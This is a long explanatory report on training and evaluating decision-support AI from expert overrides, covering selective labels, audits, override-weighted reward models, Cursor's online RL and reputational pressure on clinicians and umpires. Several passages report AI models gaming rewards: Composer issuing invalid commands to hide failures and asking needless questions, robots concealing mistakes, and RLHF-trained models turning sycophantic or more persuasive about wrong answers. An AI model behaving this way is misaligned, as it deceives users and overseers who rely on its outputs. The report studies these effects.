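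If the system stopped making correct referrals that clinicians usually override, it would become less useful, but its override rate would improve. In the baseline, clinicians override 105 of every 1,000 recommendations. If 50 of those recommendations were correct referrals, and clinicians overrode 40 of them, removing the 50 referrals would leave 65 overrides among 950 recommendations, and the override rate would fall from 10.5% to 6.8%.

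Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the correct one as is mathematically possible. In their example, every person would have a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, but the model accepts only the 10% with a certain trait. The retraining data contain only good outcomes, all from people with the trait. Each retraining therefore makes the model rely on the trait as heavily as it can, even though the trait makes no difference to the outcome. The example is deliberately extreme, but the error arises without anyone changing their behaviour or any outcome being recorded wrongly.

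They propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and assuming the worst about them, within a plausible range. If experience suggests that 60% to 90% of refused applicants would have repaid, the model should be trained to work well whichever figure in that range is true. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as training with every outcome known. The range has to contain the true rate, which 0% to 100% always does, but a range that wide gives the model little guidance.

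Singh and colleagues propose occasionally reintroducing rarely shown recommendations, checking them against cases kept out of training and against clinical guidelines, and keeping a list of what the system has stopped recommending. A developer could go further and randomly vary the advice for real patients to learn how the neglected options perform. Adam and colleagues think clinicians would not accept this, because similar patients might get different advice and clinicians would stop trusting the system.

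### Weighting the cases

Several statistical methods try to correct for selection, and each depends on an assumption that the log can't confirm. *Inverse probability weighting* gives more weight to cases of a kind that rarely appears in the data. It corrects for which cases are there, not for how skilled the expert was. Suppose an AI recommends a drug to 100 patients with mild disease and 100 with severe disease, and the hospital wants to know whether overriding led to better results:

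| | Mild | Severe | Unweighted bad outcomes | Weighted bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Override | 2 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 34% | 25% |
| Accept | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 18% | 30% |

Clinicians overrode mostly in severe cases, which is the only reason overriding looks almost twice as dangerous as accepting when cases are unweighted. Clinicians overrode the advice for 20 of the 100 mild patients, a probability of 20%, so each of those 20 counts as five patients. Each of the 80 severe patients whose clinician overrode counts as 1.25. After the same correction to the accepted cases, overriding looks slightly better than accepting. Singh and colleagues consider such methods essential for training a model on outcomes.

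The method assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A context override breaks this assumption by definition, because the clinician acted on something missing from the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) observes that existing computer science methods for selective data still make this assumption.

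Weighting also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of getting either decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because the cases that experts find easy to reject never produce an outcome. For example, the kidney alerts that clinicians overrode every time include no accepted case to give extra weight to. Even if clinicians accept one alert in 500, that one patient is weighted to represent 500, so an unlucky result could decide the whole analysis.

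When experts know things that aren't in the record, the data often support only a range of estimates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for this situation and gives exact estimates only if both assumptions hold.

### Comparing experts who see similar cases

Sometimes chance decides which expert gets a case, for instance through a shift rota. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for economists, explains how to use such chance assignment. Suppose a rota sends 10,000 similar patients to each of two groups of emergency doctors, who get the same AI advice. One group overrides 500 recommendations and the other 2,500. If 300 of the first group's patients do badly and only 240 of the second's, we can conclude, without knowing why the doctors overrode, that the 2,000 extra overrides prevented 60 bad outcomes, or three per 100 extra overrides.

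The assignment must be as good as random, and the choice of doctor must affect patients only through the overrides. The second condition is hard to meet in medicine, because doctors who override well may also examine patients more carefully or follow them up sooner. The calculation also requires that the second group would have overridden every recommendation that the first group overrode.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges in another way, called *contraction*. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because this group has the most known outcomes. The algorithm then chooses which of these defendants it would have detained, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They can then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return to court with the stricter judge's result, without guessing any unseen outcomes.

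*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed a related method for the bail overrides themselves. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A developer who trained a model on those overrides would be adding mostly noise.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. Both this result and the earlier one may be right, because they concern different places and tools, and the Dane County comparison counts unnecessary cash bail as an error. Neither shows whether experts' overrides are worth learning from in general.

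In the Dane County trial, researchers randomly chose which cases came with a recommendation, so they did not depend on a convenient rota. A made-up example shows how this helps even though some outcomes are hidden. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number *X* in each would offend if released. Without the tool, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 100 offend. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 90 offend, so there are 10 fewer mistaken releases. Without the tool, the judge demands cash from the other 300 people. Of these, *X* − 100 would have offended, so 400 − *X* demands were unnecessary. With the tool, the judge demands cash from 280 people, and 370 − *X* demands were unnecessary. That is 30 fewer whatever *X* is, so the tool prevents 40 errors in total, although the number of errors in each group remains unknown.

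This works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. That assumption could fail if the judge tells defendants about the recommendation. In the real trial, showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Such trials measure whether the advice helps, but they don't identify which accepted recommendations were wrong. Comparisons between experts also miss some of these errors, because an error that every expert accepts creates no difference between them.

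### Auditing accepted cases

The most direct way to find missed errors is to have another expert review a random sample of accepted recommendations. Experts accept 928 of the 1,000 recommendations in both the better-AI and the quieter-experts situations, but 16 of those are wrong in the first situation and 55 in the second. An audit of 300 would therefore find about 5 errors in the first and about 18 in the second. The first count would rarely be above 10 by chance, and the second would rarely be below it. An audit of 50 would find about one error or about three, which is too small a difference to tell the two situations apart.

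With the audit and a review of the overrides, the hospital can also solve the equation at the start of this section. Suppose reviewers find that 45 of the 72 overrides were justified, and the audit finds 18 errors in 300 accepted recommendations. That implies about 56 missed errors among all 928 accepted recommendations, and about 101 errors in all. The AI's error rate is about 10%, so the hospital can conclude that the AI has not improved. The experts caught about 45% of the errors and overrode 27 of roughly 899 correct recommendations, or 3%.

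All this assumes that the auditors are right. If they found every real error but also wrongly objected to 3% of correct recommendations, they would report about 14 errors instead of 5 for the better AI and about 26 instead of 18 for the quieter experts. The difference between the two barely changes, but the better AI's missed errors look almost three times as common as they are. A hospital can therefore trust a change between two audits by the same reviewers more than it can trust either total.

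Some cases have no right answer to check against. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies cardiac arrest patients, for whom treatment decisions can hide whether they would have recovered. It uses the real outcome where that is certain and experts' guesses about what would have happened where it is not. These guesses are imperfect and may share the biases of the original treatment decision.

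Auditors' time is limited, so it makes sense to concentrate on doubtful cases without ignoring the rest. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for an AI that attaches a confidence score to each decision. An expert reviews every decision below a threshold and a random sample of those above it, say 5%. Each error found in a 5% sample counts as 20, because the expert had a one-in-20 chance of seeing it. This is inverse probability weighting again, but without the usual doubts about the probabilities, because the organisation chose them. An error in the random sample raises the threshold sharply, so the expert reviews more cases, while an error below the threshold lowers it a little.

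Over time, the share of errors that nobody reviews settles near a target the organisation has chosen. The proof holds however the errors arise, as long as auditors always recognise and correct them. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, although poor scores mean more reviews.

The guarantee takes a lot of data. The gap between the expected share of unreviewed errors and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ) / *n*, where γ is the rate of random checks, η controls how fast the threshold moves and *n* is the expected number of errors so far. With γ at 5% and η at 0.1, it takes 3,000 errors to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. At a 10% error rate, that means 30,000 recommendations and at least 1,500 reviews. The 50 busy clinicians whom Singh and colleagues describe would receive that many recommendations in under two weeks, but one of them alone would need about a year or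 longer.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as screening harmful requests to language models, where the expert's review replaces the AI's decision before it takes effect. A hospital that audits accepted recommendations usually does so after treatment has started, too late to prevent the errors it finds. The audit also has to include patients for whom the system made no recommendation, or it would leave out patients like those whose sepsis the Epic model missed.

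## How a model is trained on overrides

Audits measure how often an AI is wrong, but improving it also requires examples of better answers. An override often provides one, because a clinician who turns down a recommendation usually does something else. A developer can store the two actions as a *preference pair*, with the clinician's choice marked as better. In the heart-failure case, the cardiology referral is marked as better than the SGLT2 inhibitor for that patient.

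Language models learn from such pairs through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Singh and colleagues would do the same with clinical actions instead of answers.

Clinicians' pairs can be more informative than ordinary RLHF pairs, in which the AI usually writes both answers, because a clinician can choose an action that the AI never considered. Modifications are the most useful. If the AI recommends 10 mg of a drug and the clinician prescribes 5 mg, the developer learns that the advice was nearly right and that the dose should go down. A rejection provides only half a pair until someone finds out what the clinician did instead, so Singh and colleagues want software to link each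 rejection to the clinician's next action for that patient. Acceptances are harder to use because the record contains only one action. The method pairs it with what would have happened without the AI, which someone has to guess.

### Turning choices into scores

To get from pairs to scores, Singh and colleagues start from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each action has a score *R*, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will choose action A over action B:

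P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

People choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A is one point ahead, and 95% of the time if A is three points ahead. These percentages depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

Developers fit a reward model by inferring scores from choices. Suppose clinicians saw 100 similar patients, started the drug for 30 and referred the other 70. The score difference that makes these choices most likely is ln(30/70), or −0.85, so the drug scores 0.85 points below the referral. Because real patients differ, developers use a neural network that takes a patient's data and a proposed action and produces a score. They adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

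These scores measure what clinicians choose, which may not be what helps patients. Singh and colleagues also let the score depend on the clinic's payment contract because they want it to include financial as well as clinical value. As a result, the same drug for the same patient could score differently at two clinics.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two ways a developer can use the scores. The developer can generate several candidate answers and return the one with the highest score, or train the model towards high-scoring answers, with a setting that controls how strongly the training favours them. Either way, errors in the scores matter more than they would in a random sample, because an answer that the reward model overrates is more likely to be returned or reinforced.

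### A correct treatment that most clinicians reject

Singh and colleagues illustrate what they call *suppression bias* with an example of 50 clinicians and a heart failure drug that is the right treatment but difficult to start. Thirty-five of the clinicians have little skill in treating heart failure and refer the patient instead. The other 15 are skilled and start the drug. A reward model that counts all the clinicians equally learns that referral is better, and the AI then stops recommending the drug.

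Their remedy is to give skilled clinicians more influence. Each clinician has an estimated skill κ (kappa) between 0 and 1 in each area of medicine, and each of the clinician's decisions gets the weight

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

The constant β₀ gives everyone some influence, and β₁ sets how much skill adds to it. Singh and colleagues put the unskilled group's κ at about 0.2 but give no values for the skilled group's κ or the constants. The table uses assumed values of 0.9 for the skilled group's κ and 1 for β₀.

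| β₁ | Total weight for referral (35 clinicians) | Total weight for the drug (15 clinicians) | Drug's share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 1 | 42 | 28.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 70 | 82.5 | 54% |
| 10 | 105 | 150 | 59% |

So the correction works only if β₁ is large enough, in this case more than about three times β₀. It also needs accurate skill estimates. If the software estimated the two groups' skill at 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.9, referral would rank above the drug even with β₁ at 10. And if more than about 82% of the clinicians were unskilled and chose referral, no choice of constants would make the drug rank first.

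The method treats a lack of skill as noise. In the formula for a single choice, the weight multiplies the gap between the scores, so a low weight moves the predicted probabilities towards 50/50 but never makes the worse action the more likely choice. But in another of the paper's examples, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the correct drug, compared with 15% of experienced internists. The inexperienced group is making the same mistake, and a lower weight can only reduce its effect.

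As a second safeguard, software estimates which of the five types each override belongs to, and a likely capability override counts for less in training the reward model. This could help a lot in the 70% case if the software correctly classified the referrals as capability overrides. But it classifies overrides partly by comparing the clinician with skilled colleagues, so it relies on the same skill estimates.

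### Estimating skill and scores together

Nobody hands the developer a list of skilled clinicians. Singh and colleagues would estimate skill from the override records themselves, in a loop:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and check how well it predicts each clinician's decisions. Clinicians whose decisions it predicts well get a high κ.
2. Hold the skill estimates fixed and retrain the reward model, with each decision weighted by β(κ).
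3. Repeat, since a new reward model changes the skill estimates and new estimates change the weights.

They suggest updating skill weekly and the reward model monthly, because information on outcomes arrives slowly.

The loop can reinforce a wrong answer if it starts with the wrong skill estimates. If the same 50 clinicians start with equal weights, with β₀ at 1 and β₁ at 10, the first reward model ranks referral above the drug because 70% of them chose it. That model predicts the decisions of the 35 unskilled clinicians well and those of the 15 skilled ones badly. If the unskilled group's skill estimate then becomes 0.9 and the skilled group's becomes 0.2, referral's share of the weight rises from 70% to 89% in the next round (350 of 395 units). If the loop had started with the correct skill estimates, it would have favoured the drug, and later rounds would have reinforced that result.

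This example is harsher than practice would be, because a skill estimate draws on many decisions in an area of medicine, and the 15 clinicians might match the model's predictions on most of the others. Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity. They would base the first skill estimates on credentials, experience and specialty training, but would also weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks.

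Their main protection is to check the finished reward model against patients' known outcomes in cases kept out of training. If the actions the model favours are associated with worse outcomes in these cases, they discard it and start again, relying more on the initial skill estimates. Because they do not train on outcomes, the check is independent of the clinicians' opinions. But it is only as good as the adjustment for differences between patients, and a model that is wrong about one treatment could still pass if it is right about most others.

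The check matters most when the skilled clinicians are wrong. If they all trained in the same place and share a bad habit, the weights give that habit more influence than a simple vote would. Singh and colleagues identify this risk and also warn that a skilled clinician's unjustified overrides for minority patients could teach the AI to treat those patients differently. They consider a fairness constraint necessary before anyone uses the method at scale.

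Singh and colleagues published this framework in April 2026, before they had tested its predictions, and wrote that validation was "underway". They work at a company called Altitude and developed the method from experience with a live system, in which recommendations gradually disappeared because clinicians lacked the skill to carry them out. Their figures for clinicians and override rates are illustrations, and they have not shown that the loop settles on the right answer when it includes the software that sorts overrides into types.

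### What the method does to the clinicians

The method estimates skill, so it cannot use anonymous records, although a stable pseudonym would be enough for the weights. Singh and colleagues also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which areas, whether the gaps are narrowing, and what kind of support helps. They intend the dashboard for staff development, but a nurse practitioner whose supervisor can see a low score for heart failure may well regard it as an appraisal.

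The score also rewards agreement. The AI recommends the action its reward model scores highest, so the reward model will usually predict that the clinician accepts. A clinician who accepts everything is therefore easy to predict and gets a high κ. Singh and colleagues expect patients' outcomes to expose habitual acceptance eventually, but until then a clinician could appear skilled by accepting every recommendation.

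Their formulas do not include this reaction. In them, a clinician's choice depends on the patient, the contract and the clinician's skill, but not on who will see it. If a worried clinician accepts advice that they doubt, the method records the acceptance as a preference for that advice and trains on it. Such acceptances would distort both the reward model and the skill estimates.

Singh and colleagues would track override rates separately for clinicians with high and low skill. If both rates fall towards the same low level, they treat this as a sign that the recommendations are good and the staff can follow them. Clinicians who had stopped objecting because of the dashboard would produce the same pattern, so the fall could be mistaken for success.

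Singh and colleagues mention a simpler option for organisations that cannot build the whole system. The developer weights overrides by something like experience or credentials and checks whether the AI's advice drifts towards easier actions. This cruder method would undervalue, for example, a junior nurse who is excellent at managing heart failure. But it would need only a job category and years of experience, which the employer already has, so clinicians would have less reason to change how they decide.

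### Learning where experts agree

A different approach is to trust experts only where they are consistent with each other. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) train a model on experts' decisions in cases where experts would consistently make the same decision, and on recorded outcomes in all other cases.

Usually only one expert sees each case, so the method can't count votes. It first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, then uses *influence functions* to estimate how much a prediction would change if particular training cases counted for less. The experts are probably consistent on a new case if many experts' past decisions support the prediction, and probably inconsistent if the prediction depends on one or two experts or if different experts' decisions favor opposite predictions.

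In the 70% case, the clinicians disagree, so this method would use outcomes instead of giving either group more weight. It would not require judging which clinicians were skilled, though decisions by the same person would still have to be linked, which could be done with a pseudonym.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a clinical setting and on real child welfare decisions, and it predicted better than models trained on outcomes alone or experts' decisions alone. The real decisions came from hotline calls in Allegheny County between 2010 and 2014, before workers there had a risk score, so none were overrides. This may be an advantage, because experts who have all seen the same recommendation may agree because it influenced them, and the method could treat their agreement as independent support. The method also fails when experts share a bias, because they then agree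 on the wrong answer.

### Learning from an operator who takes control

Robotics has a close parallel to overrides. A human operator watches a robot work and takes control when it is about to make a mistake. If a robot arm reaches for a cup at a bad angle, for example, the operator steers it back, finishes the grasp and returns control to the robot. The developer then trains the robot to imitate what the operator did.

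These corrections are valuable because they cover situations that the robot's own errors created. An operator who only demonstrated the task from the beginning would rarely put the arm at that bad angle, so the robot would see few examples of how to recover. Overrides have the same advantage over ordinary medical records because they occur mostly in cases where the AI's advice seemed inadequate.

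The timing of an intervention also helps show which actions were at fault. People take a moment to react, so the mistake probably happened in the seconds before the operator took control, and a developer can mark the robot's actions in those seconds as bad. Periods without intervention count only as weak approval, because the operator may have been looking elsewhere or curious to see whether the robot would recover, just as a clinician may accept a recommendation without reading it. Operators also differ in how early they step in, so a robot trained by a nervous operator will learn to avoid actions that a relaxed operator would have allowed.

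Some developers only penalise the robot each time the operator takes over, without training it to imitate the operator. The advantage is that the operator only has to be good at recognising trouble, not at the task itself. But this trains the robot to avoid takeovers, so it can improve its score by making its mistakes harder to see.

### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants provide the largest working example of training on acceptance and rejection. Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these acceptances and rejections. Tab was then handling more than 400 million requests a day.

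They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to show a suggestion only when it has at least that chance of being accepted. The training method makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. It works only with responses to the current version of the model, so about every two hours Cursor releases a new version, collects responses to it and trains again. A hospital that had to wait 90 days to learn whether a patient had been readmitted could not retrain this often.

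The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that programmers didn't want.

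That tradeoff works well in a code editor, where a missing suggestion means a few extra keystrokes. The same reward would be dangerous in a clinic. A correct referral that clinicians accept only 20% of the time would receive an average reward of −0.05, so the AI would learn not to recommend it.

A rejection in a code editor can also mean very little. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of Cursor's system built with open software. The imitation logs a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so it logs a rejection even if the programmer spends 11 seconds checking whether the suggestion is correct. In medicine, the same rule would record the most careful readers as disagreeing with the AI.

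Companies have responded partly by measuring what happens to suggestions after users accept them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its assistant, Copilot, raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted characters that programmers kept by 20%. Keeping a suggestion is better evidence of its quality than accepting it, although people also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed. For another type of suggestion, GitHub built an automatic grader that rates the quality of edits, so it can train on code that no user has accepted or rejected. The grader puts no pressure on users, but someone still has to check that its ratings are accurate.

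### Models that learn to avoid rejection

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

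Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. To read a file or run a program, it has to issue a command in the right format. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid commands as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

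A clinical AI trained to avoid overrides might similarly often give vague advice, such as "consider specialist input if symptoms persist", because few clinicians would reject it. Managers would at least have a chance of noticing, as Cursor did, because the advice would become visibly less specific.

Jackson and his colleagues at Cursor argue that real users make cheating harder, because they are trying to get something done and object when the model fails them. This is convincing for broken commands and needless questions, which users can see. It is much less so for an error that looks like a good answer. A model can then reduce rejections by becoming more convincing, as a made-up example shows. An AI gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and experts override 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The developer can choose between two updates:

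| | Original | More accurate | More persuasive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Overrides | 105 | 94 | 85 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 32 | 60 |

Rewarding a model for fewer overrides selects the persuasive update over the accurate one, even though experts then miss almost twice as many errors. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever lowers the number of overrides, and more convincing explanations for wrong answers lower it.

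The best-known attempt to observe this effect is now mostly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and argue for their answers, and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs tended to write only two or three simple tests. They then paid 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

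After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more often correct. Among questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the judges' detection rate fell sharply:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
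| Programming | 70% | 52% |

The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' tests. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers and programs instead, the model improved and misled people far less often.

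These numbers deserve little weight today. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the others, so their critique doesn't rule out the effect there. In a version posted on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

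A related problem arose in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping such behaviour in check. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

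How the update came to be released matters to anyone who plans to evaluate an AI by its acceptance rate. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. User ratings had helped to cause the fault, so they couldn't reveal it.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found the same combination of approval and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true but misleading statements, which gave evaluators a worse basis for a decision even though they were happier with the answers.

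Current models are also good at changing people's minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) selected questions on which people were about 90% confident but right only half the time. Language models persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders. This shows what a model could exploit, but the study did not involve training on rejections, so it doesn't show that override data would lead a model to do so. Professionals deciding about their own cases, whom the study did not test, may be harder to persuade.

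Auditing accepted recommendations and reviewing the overrides would show a fall in the detection rate after an update, but not whether it fell because the model became more persuasive or because experts became more reluctant to override it.

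## How being recorded changes the decision to override

An expert who doubts a recommendation may consider both the case itself and how an override will look to people who later read the record. This can keep the expert from overriding even when the evidence supports doing so. It can also encourage overriding, because in some workplaces frequently agreeing with a computer looks worse than frequently disagreeing with it.

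### Why a capable expert may conform

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) mathematically models experts who want to seem competent. An employer can observe what an expert did, how it turned out, or both. Observing the result gives the expert a reason to be right, but observing the decision can give the expert a reason to ignore useful evidence and do whatever people expect a competent expert to do.

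In the model, each expert is either good or bad, and neither the expert nor the employer knows which. The expert receives a private clue about the case, which is more reliable for good experts, and then makes a decision. The expert cares only about the probability the employer will then assign to the expert being good.

Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it fits overrides well. Suppose half of all doctors are good and the AI is right half the time. When the AI is right, a good doctor always recognises it. When the AI is wrong, a good doctor does no better than a coin toss, and a bad doctor never does better than a coin toss. If all doctors followed their own judgement, an employer who saw both decisions and results would estimate these chances that a doctor is good:

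| Doctor's decision | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept | 67% | 50% |
| Override | 0% | 50% |

Only bad doctors override correct recommendations, so one mistaken override proves a doctor is bad. Accepting is never worse for a doctor's reputation than overriding, and it is better whenever the AI is right. Doctors who understand this accept every recommendation, so 50% of their decisions are right and the employer learns nothing about who is good. If the employer saw only whether each decision was right, doctors would do best by following their own judgement, and 62.5% of their decisions would be right.

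In this model, experts set aside their own judgement and conform only when one response would make them look much more able than the other. If good doctors recognised at least 75% of wrong recommendations, doctors could safely follow their own judgement even with the employer watching. Recording should therefore discourage overrides less in an organisation where the best clinicians are known for catching the AI's errors than in one where they are known for following protocol. Prat also notes that experts who know something about their own ability conform less, although his main results still hold.

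Real doctors also care about their patients, but a second example, with made-up numbers, shows how strong the pull of reputation can be. A doctor is 70% sure that the AI is wrong. A justified override would earn one point of reputation and a mistaken one would cost six. Accepting a wrong recommendation would cost only one point, because most colleagues would have accepted it too, and accepting a correct one would change nothing. The expected results are:

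- Override: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1 points
- Accept: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7 points

A doctor who cared only about reputation would override the AI only when more than 75% sure it was wrong, and so would accept some recommendations they thought were probably wrong. If wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding harm patients equally, the right threshold is 50%.

This calculation assumes that the hospital discovers every mistake, but an accepted error usually looks like ordinary agreement. If the hospital discovers only one missed error in ten, accepting a wrong recommendation loses the doctor 0.1 points on average, and the doctor has to be about 85% sure before overriding. Prat similarly concludes that an employer can observe decisions more safely the more often it learns their results. It is therefore risky to show a manager an override log in which most outcomes are still blank.

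Prat's reasoning suggests that an employer should not look at decisions before their results are known. If the result is whether a patient is admitted to hospital within 90 days, the employer would have to wait three months. A promise to wait is hard to keep, because once a decision has been made the employer always gains something by looking. The promise only helps if experts believe it when they make their decisions.

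Prat offers little direct evidence. He cites a finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitored the pension funds more closely. Pension fund clients met the managers and heard about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

### Umpires whose calls a machine can reverse

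Tennis is a good test of whether experts avoid the mistakes that hurt them most, because cameras record where the ball landed whatever the officials called. Professional tournaments began letting players challenge calls in 2006. Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, decides each challenge, and a screen shows the ball's path to the whole stadium. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches from before a tournament allowed challenges with 589 from afterwards.

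Reversing an "in" call is simple because the challenger normally wins the point. Reversing an "out" call is more awkward because the call has already stopped the rally. The umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls "in". The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. Carelessness does not explain the shift, because the officials' error rate for all balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

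Officials shifted towards mistaken "in" calls even though challenges corrected 33.8% of those and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls, so the likelihood of a reversal cannot explain the change. They probably shifted because having a mistaken "in" call reversed was less unpleasant. Within matches, officials' close calls also shifted away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and shifted more after a mistaken "out" call.

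Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. Umpires also differ from clinicians in that they decide first and the machine's call is final. Still, the result suggests that a hospital should not monitor total accuracy alone. Clinicians under review could make fewer mistaken overrides but miss more of the AI's errors, leaving their total number of mistakes unchanged.

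Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call and have a machine check it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026. In 2026 the boundary between umpires' balls and strikes moved towards the machine's by more than earlier trends predicted. Umpires' consistency in applying that boundary mostly followed its existing trend. After a call was reversed, umpires briefly adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the adjustment did not reliably last into the next game. The league also changed the definition of the strike zone that year, so the challenges may not have caused the whole shift.

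Lee and colleagues use *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's *sensitivity*, or ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from their *criterion*, or how much evidence they need before choosing one answer. Experts who become more sensitive to the AI's errors can detect more of them while making fewer false overrides. Experts who only adopt a stricter criterion for overriding also make fewer false overrides, but they detect fewer errors. Chilling mainly changes the criterion, as with the quieter experts described earlier.

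Players' challenges in the baseball system also resemble expert overrides. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Players won 53.6% of their 8,447 challenges up to late August, but they left many mistaken calls unchallenged. They may not have noticed these mistakes, or they may have been saving their challenges, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. A hospital that counts only mistaken overrides against its clinicians gives them a similar reason to override only in the clearest cases.

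### When agreeing looks bad

Whether recording reduces overrides depends on what experts believe their audience wants. The American judges who followed more recommendations to detain defendants just before elections presumably thought that voters would punish a mistaken release. A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient, because some of the blame for a mistaken release could fall on the algorithm. Almog and colleagues describe a study by Albright (2026), which found that lenient bail recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same.

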